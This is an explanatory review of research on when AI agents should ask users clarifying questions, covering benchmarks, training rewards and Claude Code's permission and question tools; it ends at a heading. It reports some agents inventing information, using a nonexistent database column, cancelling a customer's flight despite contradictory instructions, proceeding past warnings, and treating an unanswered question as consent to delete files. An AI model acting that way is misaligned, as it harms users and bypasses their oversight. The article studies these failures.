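An agent with low confidence does not always need to ask the user a question. An agent shopping for a shirt may be unsure because forty shirts fit the description or because the user never gave a size, but it needs the user's answer only for the size. In *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, Matsnev (2026) prompts the model to report two numbers at each step: its confidence in the next action and its uncertainty about the request. The agent asks when its uncertainty about the request passes a threshold.

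Matsnev tested five models on tasks, half of which lacked a necessary detail, and scored them by F1, which is high only if a model asks about most of the incomplete tasks and few of the complete ones. On simulated household tasks, having the model report two numbers instead of a single confidence score raised the average F1 by 73%. The model still has to judge its own uncertainty, and the threshold does not depend on how serious a mistake would be.

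An agent has a better basis for that judgement when it uses software tools. It uses a tool by calling a function, such as one that books a flight, and filling in parameters such as the date and destination. The tool's definition lists the parameters and often their permitted values, so the agent can check what is missing. *Structured Uncertainty guided Clarification for LLM Agents* (Suri, Mathur and colleagues, 2025) introduced SAGE-Agent, which bases its questions on these definitions.

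SAGE-Agent first lists possible tool calls and marks any parameter that the request leaves open. A parameter with a known value gets a certainty of 1. An open parameter gets 1 divided by the number of values still possible, or a tiny number if the possible values are unlimited. The certainty of the whole call is the product of its parameters' certainties.

Suppose the invoice system's payment tool needs a department and a payment date, and there are two possible departments and three possible dates. That makes six possible calls, each with a 1/6 chance of being right. If the manager names the department, three calls remain and the chance rises to 1/3, a gain of 1/6. If the manager instead names the date, two calls remain and the chance rises to 1/2, a gain of 1/3. SAGE-Agent would therefore ask about the date first. Suri and colleagues call this gain the expected value of perfect information,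 because the calculation assumes that the manager's answer is correct and leaves only one possible value for that detail.

In this example, SAGE-Agent asks about the date first only because the date has more possible values. Charging the wrong department might be a much worse mistake than paying a few days late, but the calculation treats all wrong calls as equally bad. It also starts by assuming that all permitted values are equally likely, even if the company nearly always pays on the due date.

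To prevent repetition, the agent subtracts 0.5 from a question's score for each earlier question about the same parameter. The gain is a change in probability and cannot exceed 1, so a third question about the same parameter cannot have a positive score.

The agent stops asking questions when it is certain enough of its best tool call, when it has reached its question limit, or when the best remaining question scores less than a tenth of the best call's certainty. For example, if the best call has a certainty of 50%, a question must raise the chance of success by at least 5 percentage points. If the tool then returns an error, the agent can ask about it.

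Suri and colleagues built a benchmark called ClarifyBench, with 92 tools for documents, vehicles, stock trading, travel and files. A language model plays the user and answers the agent's questions. These are the results for ambiguous requests with GPT-4o:

| Agent | Correct tool calls | Questions per task |
|---|---|---|
| Basic agent that can ask | 42.9% | 2.68 |
| Active Task Disambiguation, which compares sampled solutions | 45.6% | 3.42 |
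| Basic agent given the tool definitions | 55.7% | 2.56 |
| SAGE-Agent | 59.7% | 1.39 |

Most of the improvement in accuracy came from the tool definitions, which raised the basic agent's score by nearly 13 points when added to its prompt. SAGE-Agent's calculation added another 4 points, but its larger effect was to cut the number of questions almost in half. In a smaller test, the repetition penalty alone reduced questions by 18% to 27% and changed accuracy by less than 3%, so the questions it removed were mostly redundant.

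SAGE-Agent still asked an average of 1.08 questions per task when the request contained everything it needed. The other agents asked about twice as many, but a user who has given complete instructions would presumably find even one question annoying.

### Training models to ask informative questions

These methods run their calculations each time the agent has to decide. Developers can also train a model to ask better questions, which requires a reward that distinguishes useful questions from useless ones. Suri and colleagues tried a simple version that gives a correct tool call a higher reward if the agent was certain, and a question a higher reward if it was uncertain. They tested it on When2Call, where a model must choose between calling a tool, asking a question, declining and answering directly. Accuracy rose from 36.5% to 65.2% for a small model, Qwen2.5-3B. The larger 7B version reached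 62.9% with this reward, compared with 45.1% with an ordinary one.

A reward of this kind teaches a model when to ask but does not measure what the question achieved. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, measure that directly. They train a separate small model, the clarifier, which watches an agent use its tools and decides after each step whether to question the user. During training, the software has a written statement of what the user really wants. It calculates how probable the clarifier finds that statement before and after the exchange with the user:

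reward = (log *P*(goal | conversation, question, answer) − log *P*(goal | conversation)) / *L*

*L* is the length of the statement in tokens, the pieces of text a language model processes, so a long goal doesn't earn a larger reward just for being long. The reward is positive if the exchange made the true goal more probable, and zero if the clarifier stays silent. A distracting question can make the goal less probable and earn a negative reward, so silence is sometimes the best choice. The average reward rose from near zero to about 0.15 after 200 training steps, meaning an exchange then made each token of the goal about 16% more probable on average.

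The simulated user has to withhold some information for this to work. If it revealed everything in reply to "Can you tell me more?", the clarifier would learn to ask that every time. Deng and colleagues therefore used a simulator that gives information only in response to a specific, relevant question.

A clarifier trained on 500 conversations from an online shop was tested on 115 new retail tasks and 50 airline tasks. Averaged over five agents, the success rate rose from 23.6% without questions to 27.3% with 1.2 questions per task. An untrained clarifier several times larger asked 2.6 questions per task and slightly lowered the success rate, to 23.0%.

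The improvement was small partly because there was little to gain. One of the agents, Qwen3-8B, completed 15.4% of tasks from vague instructions, 17.8% with the trained clarifier, and only 18% when it received the user's full intentions at the start. Most of its failures therefore had nothing to do with missing information. Allowing more questions helped only up to a moderate number, after which success levelled off or fell.

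Information gain also differs from value of information. If a customer's goal includes the reason for returning a lamp, learning that reason makes the written goal more probable and earns a reward, even when the refund would be the same whatever the reason. The measure has no term for stakes, so a detail worth €500 counts no more than one worth €5.

#### Separate rewards for when and what to ask

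A model that never asks questions gets no feedback on them, so a reward for good questions may not be enough to make it start asking. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (Li, Wu and Meng, 2026) describes CIGAsk, a training method that adds a separate reward for the decision to ask. Each training query is labeled as ambiguous or clear. If the query is ambiguous, the model gains 0.3 for asking and loses 0.3 for not asking. If the query is clear, it loses 0.3 for asking and gets nothing for not asking.

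The model earns a reward for each question based on how much the user's reply raises the probability of the right answer. A frozen copy of the model calculates that probability with the reply in the conversation and again with the reply deleted. The difference between the logarithms of the two probabilities, kept within set limits, determines the reward. The model also earns a reward for the accuracy of its final answer.

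In one test case, a financial table listed figures for 2018 and 2019, and the simulated user requested the "operating loss carryforward amount" without giving a year. An untrained model responded, "Could you provide more context?" The user repeated the request, and the model gave a wrong figure. The model trained with CIGAsk responded with a question about which period the user meant. The user answered 2019, and the model gave the right figure.

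Li and colleagues removed each reward in turn to see what it contributed, using Qwen2.5-7B and 1,952 financial questions. They measured accuracy as the word overlap between the model's answer and the correct answer, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Training | Accuracy | Accuracy after asking | Asked when ambiguous | Asked when clear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both rewards | 0.795 | 0.768 | 87.3% | 26.0% |
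| Without the reward for when to ask | 0.736 | 0.733 | 17.1% | 3.6% |
| Without the reward for what to ask | 0.744 | 0.700 | 76.3% | 16.7% |
| Neither | 0.683 | 0.657 | 8.7% | 3.5% |

Most of the change in how often the model asks comes from the reward for when to ask. The reward for what to ask mainly makes the answers more useful. It also helped to freeze the copy of the model that scores the questions. When the model being trained scored its own questions, accuracy fell to 0.607 and it asked a clarifying question on only 23% of the ambiguous queries.

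The model still asks too often. Only 16% of the queries in this dataset are ambiguous. At the rates in the table, the model would ask questions about roughly 14 ambiguous queries and 22 clear ones out of every 100, so about 60% of its questions would be unnecessary. The training also depends on ambiguity labels and a cooperative simulated user that knows the true intention. Li and colleagues did not test it with real people, who may give vaguer replies.

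### Several agents and one person

So far the burden of a question has been a fixed number. When one person supervises several agents, it also depends on which other agents are waiting. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026) study a procurement manager whose agents each handle a different purchase in *When Should AI Agents Ask?* Each agent is missing one requirement, such as the latest acceptable delivery date, which may appear in the records of earlier orders.

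In each period, an agent that is missing a requirement can search the records for it, do work that doesn't depend on it, or wait. The agent can also send the manager a question and keep working or searching while the question is open. If a search finds the requirement before the manager answers, the agent withdraws the question. The manager is available only some of the time and answers at most one question per period. The aim is to minimise the total penalty for delays, searches, interruptions and answers.

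Each failed search makes the next one less promising, because it suggests that the records don't contain the requirement. Let *p* be the initial probability that they do, and *α* the probability that a single search finds it if it is there. After *k* failed searches, the chance that the next one succeeds is:

*q*(*k*) = *pα*(1 − *α*)ᵏ / (1 − *p* + *p*(1 − *α*)ᵏ)

The top of the fraction is the probability that the requirement is in the records, *k* searches miss it and the next one finds it. The bottom is the probability that *k* searches fail, either because they miss the requirement or because it isn't in the records. If *p* and *α* are both 0.5, the chance of success falls from 25% for the first search to 17% for the second and 10% for the third.

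The value of another search depends on this chance. Suppose an agent has finished its other work and sent its question, but the manager is unavailable. A successful search would save the manager the effort of answering and spare the agent the wait. Suppose also that answering counts as a loss of 1, as does each period of delay, and that the manager is available half the time. The expected wait is then two periods, so success is worth 3. If each search counts as a loss of 0.4, the first two are worthwhile, at 0.25 × 3 = 0.75 and 0.17 × 3 = 0.5, but the third is not, because it is worth only 0.3.

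#### Why a busy agent may ask sooner

Wang and colleagues prove that an agent with other work to do can have more reason to ask its manager a question than an idle agent has. Searching for the answer takes time that the busy agent could spend on its other work, whereas the manager can answer while the agent works. An idle agent loses nothing by searching first, because it would otherwise just wait.

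In one of their examples, there is a 50% chance that the requirement is in the records, and a single search reveals whether it is. The manager is available half the time. An idle agent should search first and ask only if that fails, so the manager answers in 50% of cases. An agent with one period of other work should ask immediately and search only if the manager is unavailable, so the manager answers in 75% of cases. For the busy agent, asking first has an expected cost of 3.55, compared with 3.60 for searching first. The difference is small, but it shows that asking more often isn't necessarily a bad use of the manager's time.

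This result depends on the option to withdraw a question. If asking meant giving up the search, the busy agent in the example would do better to search first.

#### Why the order depends on every waiting question

A company might want to give each question a priority score, calculated from that agent's task alone, and have the manager answer the highest first. Wang and colleagues prove that no such score is always optimal, using three tasks:

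- Task A is urgent, with a delay cost of 4 per period, and a search has a 75% chance of finding the requirement.
- Task B has a delay cost of 1 and a 10% chance.
- Task C has a delay cost of 0.5, and only the manager can supply the requirement.

The manager is always available, and the table gives the expected total cost of each choice of first question.

| Tasks waiting | Answer A first | Answer B first | Answer C first |
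|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 6.100 | 6.135 | – |
| A, B and C | 7.650 | 7.360 | 7.860 |

With only A and B in the queue, the manager should answer A. Once C joins, the manager should answer B first, although nothing about A or B has changed. Answering A first would probably leave both B and C waiting. If the manager answers B while A's agent searches, there is a 75% chance that A will no longer need an answer, and the manager can turn to C. A score for A that ignores C can't be right in both situations.

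The ideal plan would consider all tasks at once, but the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of tasks. Wang and colleagues' Pairwise Coordination Policy approximates that plan by solving smaller problems exactly. It calculates the cost of each task with a manager to itself, and the cost of each pair of tasks sharing one. Subtracting a pair's two separate costs from its shared cost gives the added cost of sharing the manager.

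For example, suppose two agents can only wait for answers, their delay costs are 4 and 1 per period, and the manager is available half the time. The manager should answer the agent with the higher delay cost first, so the other waits two extra periods on average, which adds a cost of 2. The policy estimates the group's future cost by adding each agent's separate cost and the extra cost for each pair of agents. In each period, it chooses the combination of searches, work and questions with the lowest total of immediate and estimated future cost.

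#### How much coordination saves

Wang and colleagues compared the policy with the optimum in 864 simulated groups of three or four tasks. Its cost was 0.07% above the optimum on average and 1.87% above it in the worst case. On average, its cost was 18% lower than when agents always asked, most urgent first, and 31% lower than when they asked in random order. It was 29% lower than when agents worked until they got stuck, searched once and then asked.

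The policy kept most of those savings without the pairwise prices. When each agent weighed searching against asking as if it had its own manager, the average cost was only about 1% higher. The prices matter more as the group grows. They saved 2.3% with four tasks and 12.1% with 48, mainly because agents searched more and left the manager free for others.

A trial with real language-model agents had similar results. Groups of four agents had to choose the cheapest supplier that met an unstated deadline, while a script played the manager. When searching was expensive and the manager was always available, the pairwise policy did no better than always asking. When searching was equally expensive but the manager was available only a quarter of the time, the policy saved an average of 11.2% over the version without pairwise prices. That average comes from only ten groups, whose results varied widely,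 but it is close to the 9.4% that the model predicts.

The policy needs estimates of how often the manager is available and how likely a search is to succeed. In simulations with four tasks, underestimating the manager's availability by 20 percentage points raised the average gap to 0.74% and the worst to about 10%. In that case, the simpler version without pairwise prices did better.

The model also assumes that the manager's answers and the results of successful searches are always correct. A wrong delivery date from the manager would end the agent's search and lead it to choose the wrong supplier, but the calculation doesn't account for this. A real record may also be out of date. The model doesn't let the agent act on its best guess, as the invoice system does at 95% confidence. Wang and colleagues suggest adding that option and counting the work that must be redone if the guess is wrong.

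## A test of whether coding agents ask when they should

A coding agent rarely has a list of the details it needs, unlike an agent that calls a software tool, which can check the tool's definition for parameters it can't fill in. The coding agent may be halfway through a change before it reaches a decision that the request doesn't settle, and it can write working code without noticing there was a decision to make. In *HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) at the data company Scale AI measured how often agents notice and ask. They took 300 tasks that leading models could already solve and removed or muddled details that the solution depends on.

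Half of the tasks are changes to real software projects, and half are questions about a database, which the agent answers by writing an SQL query. The tasks contain 1,131 planted gaps, about four per task. Of these gaps, 42% are missing details, such as the time limit in a request to count "quick pit stops". 36% are ambiguous requests, such as one for "countries in the Middle East", and 22% are contradictions.

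A gap qualified only if it had one exact answer, the agent could neither find nor guess that answer, and the result would be wrong without it. Trinh and colleagues rejected gaps that an experienced developer could fill with a common default, such as three retries. They kept a task only if models passed it at most 5% of the time without asking and at least one model did well when given all the answers.

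### One task from start to finish

Suppose an analyst asks an agent how many overcrowded schools in northern California, such as those in Los Angeles, have an overall rating above 8. The gaps in this request are modelled on examples from the benchmark, but the combined task and the answers are invented.

The agent can spot the contradiction at once, since Los Angeles is in southern California. It asks which region the analyst means and learns it is the south. It then opens the database and finds that no column marks a school as overcrowded and no document defines the word. It asks how many students per classroom make a school overcrowded, and the answer is more than 32. It also finds seven rating columns with similar names, but it picks one without asking, runs the query and submits a plausible number. The analyst meant a different column, so the agent fails the task despite asking two good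 questions.

The analyst in these tests is a language model, Llama 3.3 70B, with a list of the gaps and their answers. It gives the prepared answer if a question targets a gap, and otherwise replies "irrelevant question". A vague request to clarify the requirements therefore gets no information, and a question that covers two gaps gets an answer to only one. In a validation test, the simulated analyst accepted as relevant 91% of the questions that people had judged relevant, so an agent must sometimes rephrase a good question.

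Agents discover most gaps only while working on the task. When Claude Opus 4.6 could ask questions about database tasks but couldn't look at the database, it found 11% of the gaps, compared with 61% when it had full access. So an agent can't complete these tasks by asking all its questions at the start.

### Scoring the questions

Trinh and colleagues score an agent's questions with two measures and combine them into a third, Ask-F1:

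question precision = relevant questions / all questions asked

gap recall = gaps resolved / all gaps in the task

Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Ask-F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which stays close to the lower of the two, so an agent can't earn a high score by asking about everything. In the paper's example, an agent asks 50 questions and uncovers four of a task's five gaps. Its recall is 80%, but its precision is only 4/50, or 8%. The ordinary average would be 44%, while Ask-F1 is 2 × 0.08 × 0.80 / 0.88, or about 14.5%.

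An agent can get a high Ask-F1 and still fail the task. The agent in the school example asked two relevant questions and resolved two of three gaps, so it scored 80% but failed. An agent that asked 50 questions and resolved all five gaps in a different task would score 18% but could succeed. Ask-F1 also gives precision and recall equal weight in every task, whereas a value-of-information calculation would allow more questions when a mistake would do more harm.

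### How the first models did

Trinh and colleagues gave each model three attempts at a task and counted the task as solved if one attempt succeeded.

| Tasks | Model | Solved with full information | Solved when it had to ask | Gap recall | Question precision | Ask-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Database | GPT-5.3 Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 14.0% | 55.3% | 22.3% |
| | GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% | 54.3% | 32.1% |
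| | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% | 35.6% | 44.5% |
| | Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% | 54.3% | 57.5% |
| Software | GPT-5.3 Codex | 67.3% | 2.0% | 23.5% | 56.5% | 33.2% |
| | GPT-5.4 | 67.3% | 1.3% | 27.0% | 52.3% | 35.6% |
| | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.7% | 5.3% | 36.2% | 47.5% | 41.1% |
| | Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.1% | 9.4% | 34.6% | 26.3% | 29.9% |

(Scale's announcement, *HiL-Bench* by Elfeki, Trinh and colleagues (2026), gives the best results as 38% for database tasks and 12% for software tasks.)

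The pass rates are low partly because an agent has to resolve every gap in a task. If it has an independent 61% chance of finding each gap, it will find all four in about 14% of attempts. Given three attempts, it will find all four at least once in about 36% of tasks, close to the 39% that Claude Opus 4.6 solved.

All four models did worse on software tasks than on database requests. Trinh and colleagues suggest that models have learned so many common engineering patterns that they apply one without detecting that the request left a choice open. A database request with an undefined business term is easier to recognise as incomplete.

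The models also failed in different ways. The two GPT models asked few questions, between one and two per task, and usually built on a wrong assumption. According to the documentation for one task, a column called "economic_resilience" did not exist in the production database, but GPT-5.4 used it anyway to represent "stable economic conditions". Gemini asked an average of 6.6 questions per database task, many of them too broad to get an answer. Claude explored at length, using up to five times as many tokens as other models, but often did not take the decisive step.

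According to the announcement, Claude recognised that it was stuck and submitted an answer anyway in 45% of its "alignment failures", where an agent pursues the wrong goal or invents information. But the paper's appendix shows that this is 9 of 20 failures on database tasks, in runs where Claude had no way to ask questions. When it could ask, the share was 8 of 20. The pattern is noticeable, but the samples are small.

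#### Training on the metric

Trinh and colleagues then trained a smaller model, Qwen3-32B, to ask better questions. It received a reward of 0.3 for each question that targeted a gap and a penalty of 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one. At the end of the task, it also received a reward equal to the share of gaps it had found. In a task with four gaps, a question therefore raised the expected reward if it had more than about a 15% chance of uncovering a new gap, so the reward favoured asking when in doubt.

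On database tasks, training raised Ask-F1 from 18% to 46% and the share of tasks solved from 11% to 24%. On software tasks, Ask-F1 rose from 4% to 21% and the share solved from 1% to 7%. Both precision and recall improved. Training on only one kind of task also improved the model's questions on the other, though by less. Trinh and colleagues conclude that the model learned a general skill of detecting uncertainty it can't resolve. It may also have learned something narrower, such as how to phrase a question that the simulated analyst will accept, since both kinds of task use the same analyst. The tests covered only 30 tasks of each kind.

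### Later models and everyday coding tools

Scores have since risen sharply. In early December 2026, Muse Wonder 1.0 led the leaderboard on Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* with 79.7%, followed by Claude Fable 5.2 with 77.3% and Grok 4.7 with 76.0%. GPT-6 Astra scored 65.3%, compared with 9.7% for GPT-5.4. The metric isn't labeled, but the values are consistent with the share of all 300 tasks solved in three attempts.

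The best models now solve about as many tasks by asking as Claude Opus 4.6 did with full information. Some of the rise may have causes other than better asking. Claude Opus 4.6 is now listed at 38.3%, up from 24% at launch, and Scale Labs doesn't explain the change. Two thirds of the tasks are public, so newer models may have seen them in training. The list doesn't report precision for the new leaders, so it's unclear whether they ask well or just ask a lot.

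The leaderboard also tests models under favourable instructions. Most of them run in SWE-agent, a research harness (the software that gives a model its tools and instructions), with a prompt saying that a knowledgeable person is available and that they should ask when stuck. For *HiL-Dynamics* (May 2026), Trinh, Luu and colleagues ran the tasks in harnesses that programmers use at work. With default settings, GPT-5.5 in Codex solved 7% and Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code solved 3%, while both models score about 40% on the leaderboard. The runs may not be fully comparable, but a gap this large suggests that how readily a model asks depends heavily on its harness. Some of these harnesses discourage or block questions once the agent has moved from planning to writing code.

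Stronger instructions helped Codex much more than they helped Claude Code. When instructed that it must ask questions and would fail otherwise, Codex asked 4.7 questions per attempt, up from 0.5, and solved 53% of tasks, up from 7%. With the same wording, Claude Code solved only 12%. Claude Code responded more to the removal of a clause that let it skip questions it could answer from the existing code, but its best result was still only 15%.

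A rule like this suits a test in which the code never contains the answer. In ordinary work the answer is often in the code, and a programmer would soon tire of an agent that wasn't allowed to look for it there.

### Why models stay silent

An agent may fail to ask because it doesn't notice a gap, or because it notices one and carries on anyway. *Knowing but Not Showing* (Su and Cardie, 2026) tested for both causes with 1,000 trivia questions, 575 of them ambiguous. For instance, "Who played Annie?" has different answers for the films of 1982, 1999 and 2014. Su and Cardie asked ten models to judge whether each question was ambiguous and, in a separate test, just to answer it.

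Most models recognised 60% to 80% of the ambiguous questions when asked to judge whether they were ambiguous. But when asked to answer them, even the models that asked for clarification most often did so only about 5% of the time. The rate fell further when the models also received relevant Wikipedia passages, which made an answer easier to find but couldn't show which film the user had in mind. Coding agents may have the same problem, since they usually have a whole codebase to read.

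Su and Cardie blame training that rewards answers people rate as helpful, which they say teaches models not to express uncertainty. Their experiment doesn't test that explanation. It probably overstates how well the models detected ambiguity, because most of them also labelled many clear questions as ambiguous. The models, which included GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, were old by 2026 standards, and the prompt asked them for a direct answer.

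If spotting missing information in a request and writing the code draw on different habits, it makes sense to separate the two. *Ask or Assume* (Edwards and Schuster, 2026) does this for coding agents, so that the check for missing information doesn't depend on an agent that is already working on a solution.

*CONTRA* (2026) notes that, even with this separation, Ask or Assume still relies on the model's own decision to ask and often misses necessary questions. CONTRA instead searches broadly for possible questions and keeps those whose answers would change how the program behaves, which is close to the value-of-information test. With a limit of five questions, it had a higher F1 than Ask or Assume on each of four models. It also beat the coding agents Claude Code and OpenHands when they ran on the same model.

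### When the answer arrives

An agent may ask the right question too late. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, measured the effect of delay. They gave agents 84 incomplete tasks, prevented them from asking questions, and supplied the missing information at a fixed point in each run. That point ranged from 10% to 90% of the number of steps the same model needed with full instructions. The missing detail was the goal (what to produce), an input (such as which data to use), or a constraint (a rule or limit).

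The table shows the percentage of tasks solved in at least one of three attempts. The first two rows cover short tasks with software tools, and the others cover code repairs.

| Missing detail | At the start | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% | Never |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tools: goal | 80 | 78 | 50 | 44 | 39 | 39 | 40 |
| Tools: input | 57 | 46 | 36 | 36 | 32 | 25 | 33 |
| Code: goal | 83 | 86 | 81 | 67 | 81 | 71 | 46 |
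| Code: input | 83 | 100 | 92 | 79 | 79 | 75 | 63 |
| Code: constraint | 81 | 81 | 74 | 74 | 74 | 68 | 56 |

In the tool tasks, an explanation of the goal helped almost as much 10% of the way through as at the start, but it lost most of its value by 30% and all of it by 70%. Each of these tasks took at most 20 steps and usually had one correct approach, so an agent that began with the wrong tools had little chance to recover.

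In the code repairs, agents that received the missing detail even at 90% did clearly better than those that never did, presumably because they could still edit what they had written. This contradicts the abstract, which states that any answer after the midpoint leaves the agent worse off than no answer. The delay did waste work, with unnecessary steps rising from 0.7 when the answer came at 10% to 10.4 when it came at 90%. Each row covers only 18 to 31 combinations of task and model, so small differences between rows, such as the dip to 67, mean little.

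Gulati and colleagues also recorded when three models asked questions unprompted, in 100 sessions each of simulated office work. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions, with its first question coming 43% of the way through on average. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, on average at the halfway point, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. Halfway is late to ask about a goal. But timing can't explain everything, since Claude asked later and less often than GPT-5.2 yet succeeded in 11% of sessions, compared with 3% for GPT-5.2.

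### A person who is always there and always right

The simulated analyst in HiL-Bench answers immediately at any hour and never loses patience, whereas the procurement manager's agents had to plan around a person who was often unavailable.

The analyst also never gives a wrong answer, and KnowNo's guarantee assumes the same of its user. If a person answered 10% of questions wrongly, an agent that asked one perfect question per gap would get all the right answers in about 67% of tasks, based on the average of 3.8 gaps per task (0.9 to the power of 3.8).

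HiL-Bench also includes only gaps that no sensible default could fill, so an agent that leaves one unresolved fails the task. In real work, many gaps are less serious. A programmer who doesn't specify the wording of an error message will usually accept any sensible choice, or change it later. A good agent should often pick a default, state its assumption and continue, but HiL-Bench gives no credit for this. Its results are therefore good evidence of whether agents notice serious gaps, but weaker evidence of whether they can tell serious gaps from trivial ones.

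The benchmark also has no complete tasks, in which the agent should ask nothing. *AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) has 263 pairs of tasks. In one version the agent should go ahead, and in the other a single change means that it should refuse or ask. An agent earns a point only if it handles both versions correctly, so an agent that always acts or always asks scores zero.

The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 59.5% of the pairs right. On average, the models acted correctly in 81% of the tasks where they should act, but held back in only 59% of those where they should not. Some agents cancelled a customer's flight before they noticed that the instructions for the new booking contradicted each other. In some tasks, the warning sign appeared only after work had begun, for example when two records disagreed. In 74% of the failures on those tasks, the agent went ahead after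 receiving the warning in a tool's output. The tests predate the newest models on the HiL-Bench leaderboard, so newer models may score higher.

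## Permission prompts, plans and questions in Claude Code

The simulated users in these benchmarks answer at once and never get tired. Much of the published data on how real users behave comes from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models and the coding agent Claude Code. The agent can consult its user by asking for permission to run a command, submitting a plan for approval, or asking a question with a few possible answers.

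Suppose a developer asks Claude Code to speed up the order page of an online shop. The table shows what might appear on screen. The task is invented, but the fields and replies follow Anthropic's documentation, including *Handle approvals and user input*.

| | What the developer sees | Possible replies |
|---|---|---|
| Permission prompt | Tool: Bash (runs typed commands). Command: `python3 scripts/rebuild_index.py`. Description: Rebuild the order index. | Allow once; allow and don't ask again; allow and switch to auto mode; refuse |
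| Plan | 1. Add a database index for order dates. 2. Keep customer details in memory for five minutes. 3. Delete the old cache folder. 4. Run the tests. | "Yes, and use auto mode"; "Yes, manually approve edits"; "No, keep planning" |
| Question | Freshness: How current must the order list be? (a) Live: always correct, but slower. (b) Up to five minutes old: faster, but may miss a new order. | Pick an option or type another answer |

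Developers check a single step when Claude Code shows a permission prompt, and the whole approach when it presents a plan. When it asks a question, they supply an answer instead of checking its work. In auto mode, a second AI model, called a classifier, reviews commands in the developer's place.

In plan mode, Claude reads files and explores the project but normally can't edit the code until the user approves the plan. The user can also open the plan in a text editor and change it. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* explains that a task may take dozens of actions and that users sometimes tune out repeated prompts.

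Anthropic took three attempts to build Claude Code's question tool, according to its *Seeing like an agent* (2026). Claude could already ask questions in plain text, but answering them took too long. The first attempt attached questions to a finished plan, which caused confusion because the answers might contradict the plan. The second had Claude write questions in a fixed text format, but Claude didn't follow the format reliably. In the third, Claude calls a tool that opens a dialog, and the agent stops until the user answers. Each call holds one to four questions with two to four options each. Developers have since copied the design. Tzolov's *Spring AI Agentic Patterns (Part 2)* (2026) describes a version that works with models from several companies.

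### What users approve

Users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of plans, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). An earlier post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the approval rate for prompts at 93%.

Anthropic takes the 97% approval rate as a sign that many users click through by reflex, but careful reviewers would also approve nearly all commands, because most are harmless. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's automated reviewer for its coding agent, Codex, which doesn't get tired, approves about 99% of the requests it receives.

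Users' settings are better evidence that they want to avoid the prompts. In June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that lets some commands run without a prompt. Anthropic found that 5% allowed any command, and another 43% allowed any program in a language such as Python, which is nearly as permissive. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips all permission prompts.

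*From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) surveyed roughly 200 developers. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without a close look. For six of seven types of action, developers of systems whose failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm reported approving without close review more often than other developers did. These are self-reports, and they don't show how many of the approved actions were harmful.

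*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that frequent approval may come from habit, fatigue or pressure to keep moving rather than from trust in the agent. A tool that learns a user's preferences from past clicks could therefore learn to allow actions that the user never considered.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 incident reports and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without prompts. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files. The prompt for the Python command in the table has the same problem, since it doesn't show what is in the script.

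### When Claude stops to ask

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) examined about 500,000 interactive Claude Code sessions. Claude asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. It also asked more often than users interrupted it.

The study gives these common reasons for each kind of stop:

| Why Claude stopped | Share | Why users interrupted | Share |
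|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice of approaches | 35% | To correct Claude or add technical background | 32% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% | Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| To request credentials or access | 12% | They wanted to take the next step themselves | 7% |
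| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

People are well placed to choose between approaches, because the right choice often depends on what they want. Anthropic sees Claude's more frequent questions on hard tasks as a sign that it has some sense of its own uncertainty, but cautions that Claude may ask at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions. Complex tasks also contain more decisions, so an agent without that sense might still ask more often. Claude classified the tasks and the reasons for stopping, and privacy rules prevented the researchers from checking the underlying sessions by hand.

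People with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while those with 750 did so in over 40%. More experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. A turn runs from when Claude starts working until it stops. Anthropic concludes that as users gain experience, they move from approving each step to watching and stepping in when necessary.

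The data also fit other explanations. Experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more correction, and people who distrust the agent may give up long before their 750th session. Interruption works well when Claude spends ten minutes on the wrong approach, but it can't replace approval for a command that deletes a database in one second.

The riskier pattern, in which people are less involved in harder tasks, is clearer outside Claude Code. When developers built their own agents on Claude, 87% of actions on the simplest tasks had some form of human involvement, compared with 67% on complex ones. Both figures are upper bounds, because some actions were classified as having human involvement when they had none.

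#### Questions left unanswered

In July 2026, some users discovered that Claude Code no longer waited indefinitely for their answers. If a question went unanswered for 60 seconds, the agent chose an option and started work. A developer's post on Timonweb, *Make Claude Code wait for your answer again* (2026), describes this happening while the developer paused to think about a question. According to nocode.tech, the timer didn't apply to plans or permission prompts, and Anthropic had left it out of the published list of changes.

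Anthropic soon turned the timer off by default. Thariq Shihipar, the engineer who built the question tool, apologised and explained that questions had been blocking long jobs while users were away. He hadn't meant the tool as a safety gate, but acknowledged that some users had come to rely on it as one. A question could be the last chance to stop an action for users who had turned off permission prompts.

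Users of Cursor, a rival coding tool, may have had a similar problem. According to a bug report on its forum, the agent was told that unanswered questions had been "skipped by the user" after anywhere from 44 seconds to three hours. The agent then treated the skip as consent, which is dangerous when the question is about deleting files.

### One dangerous command per session

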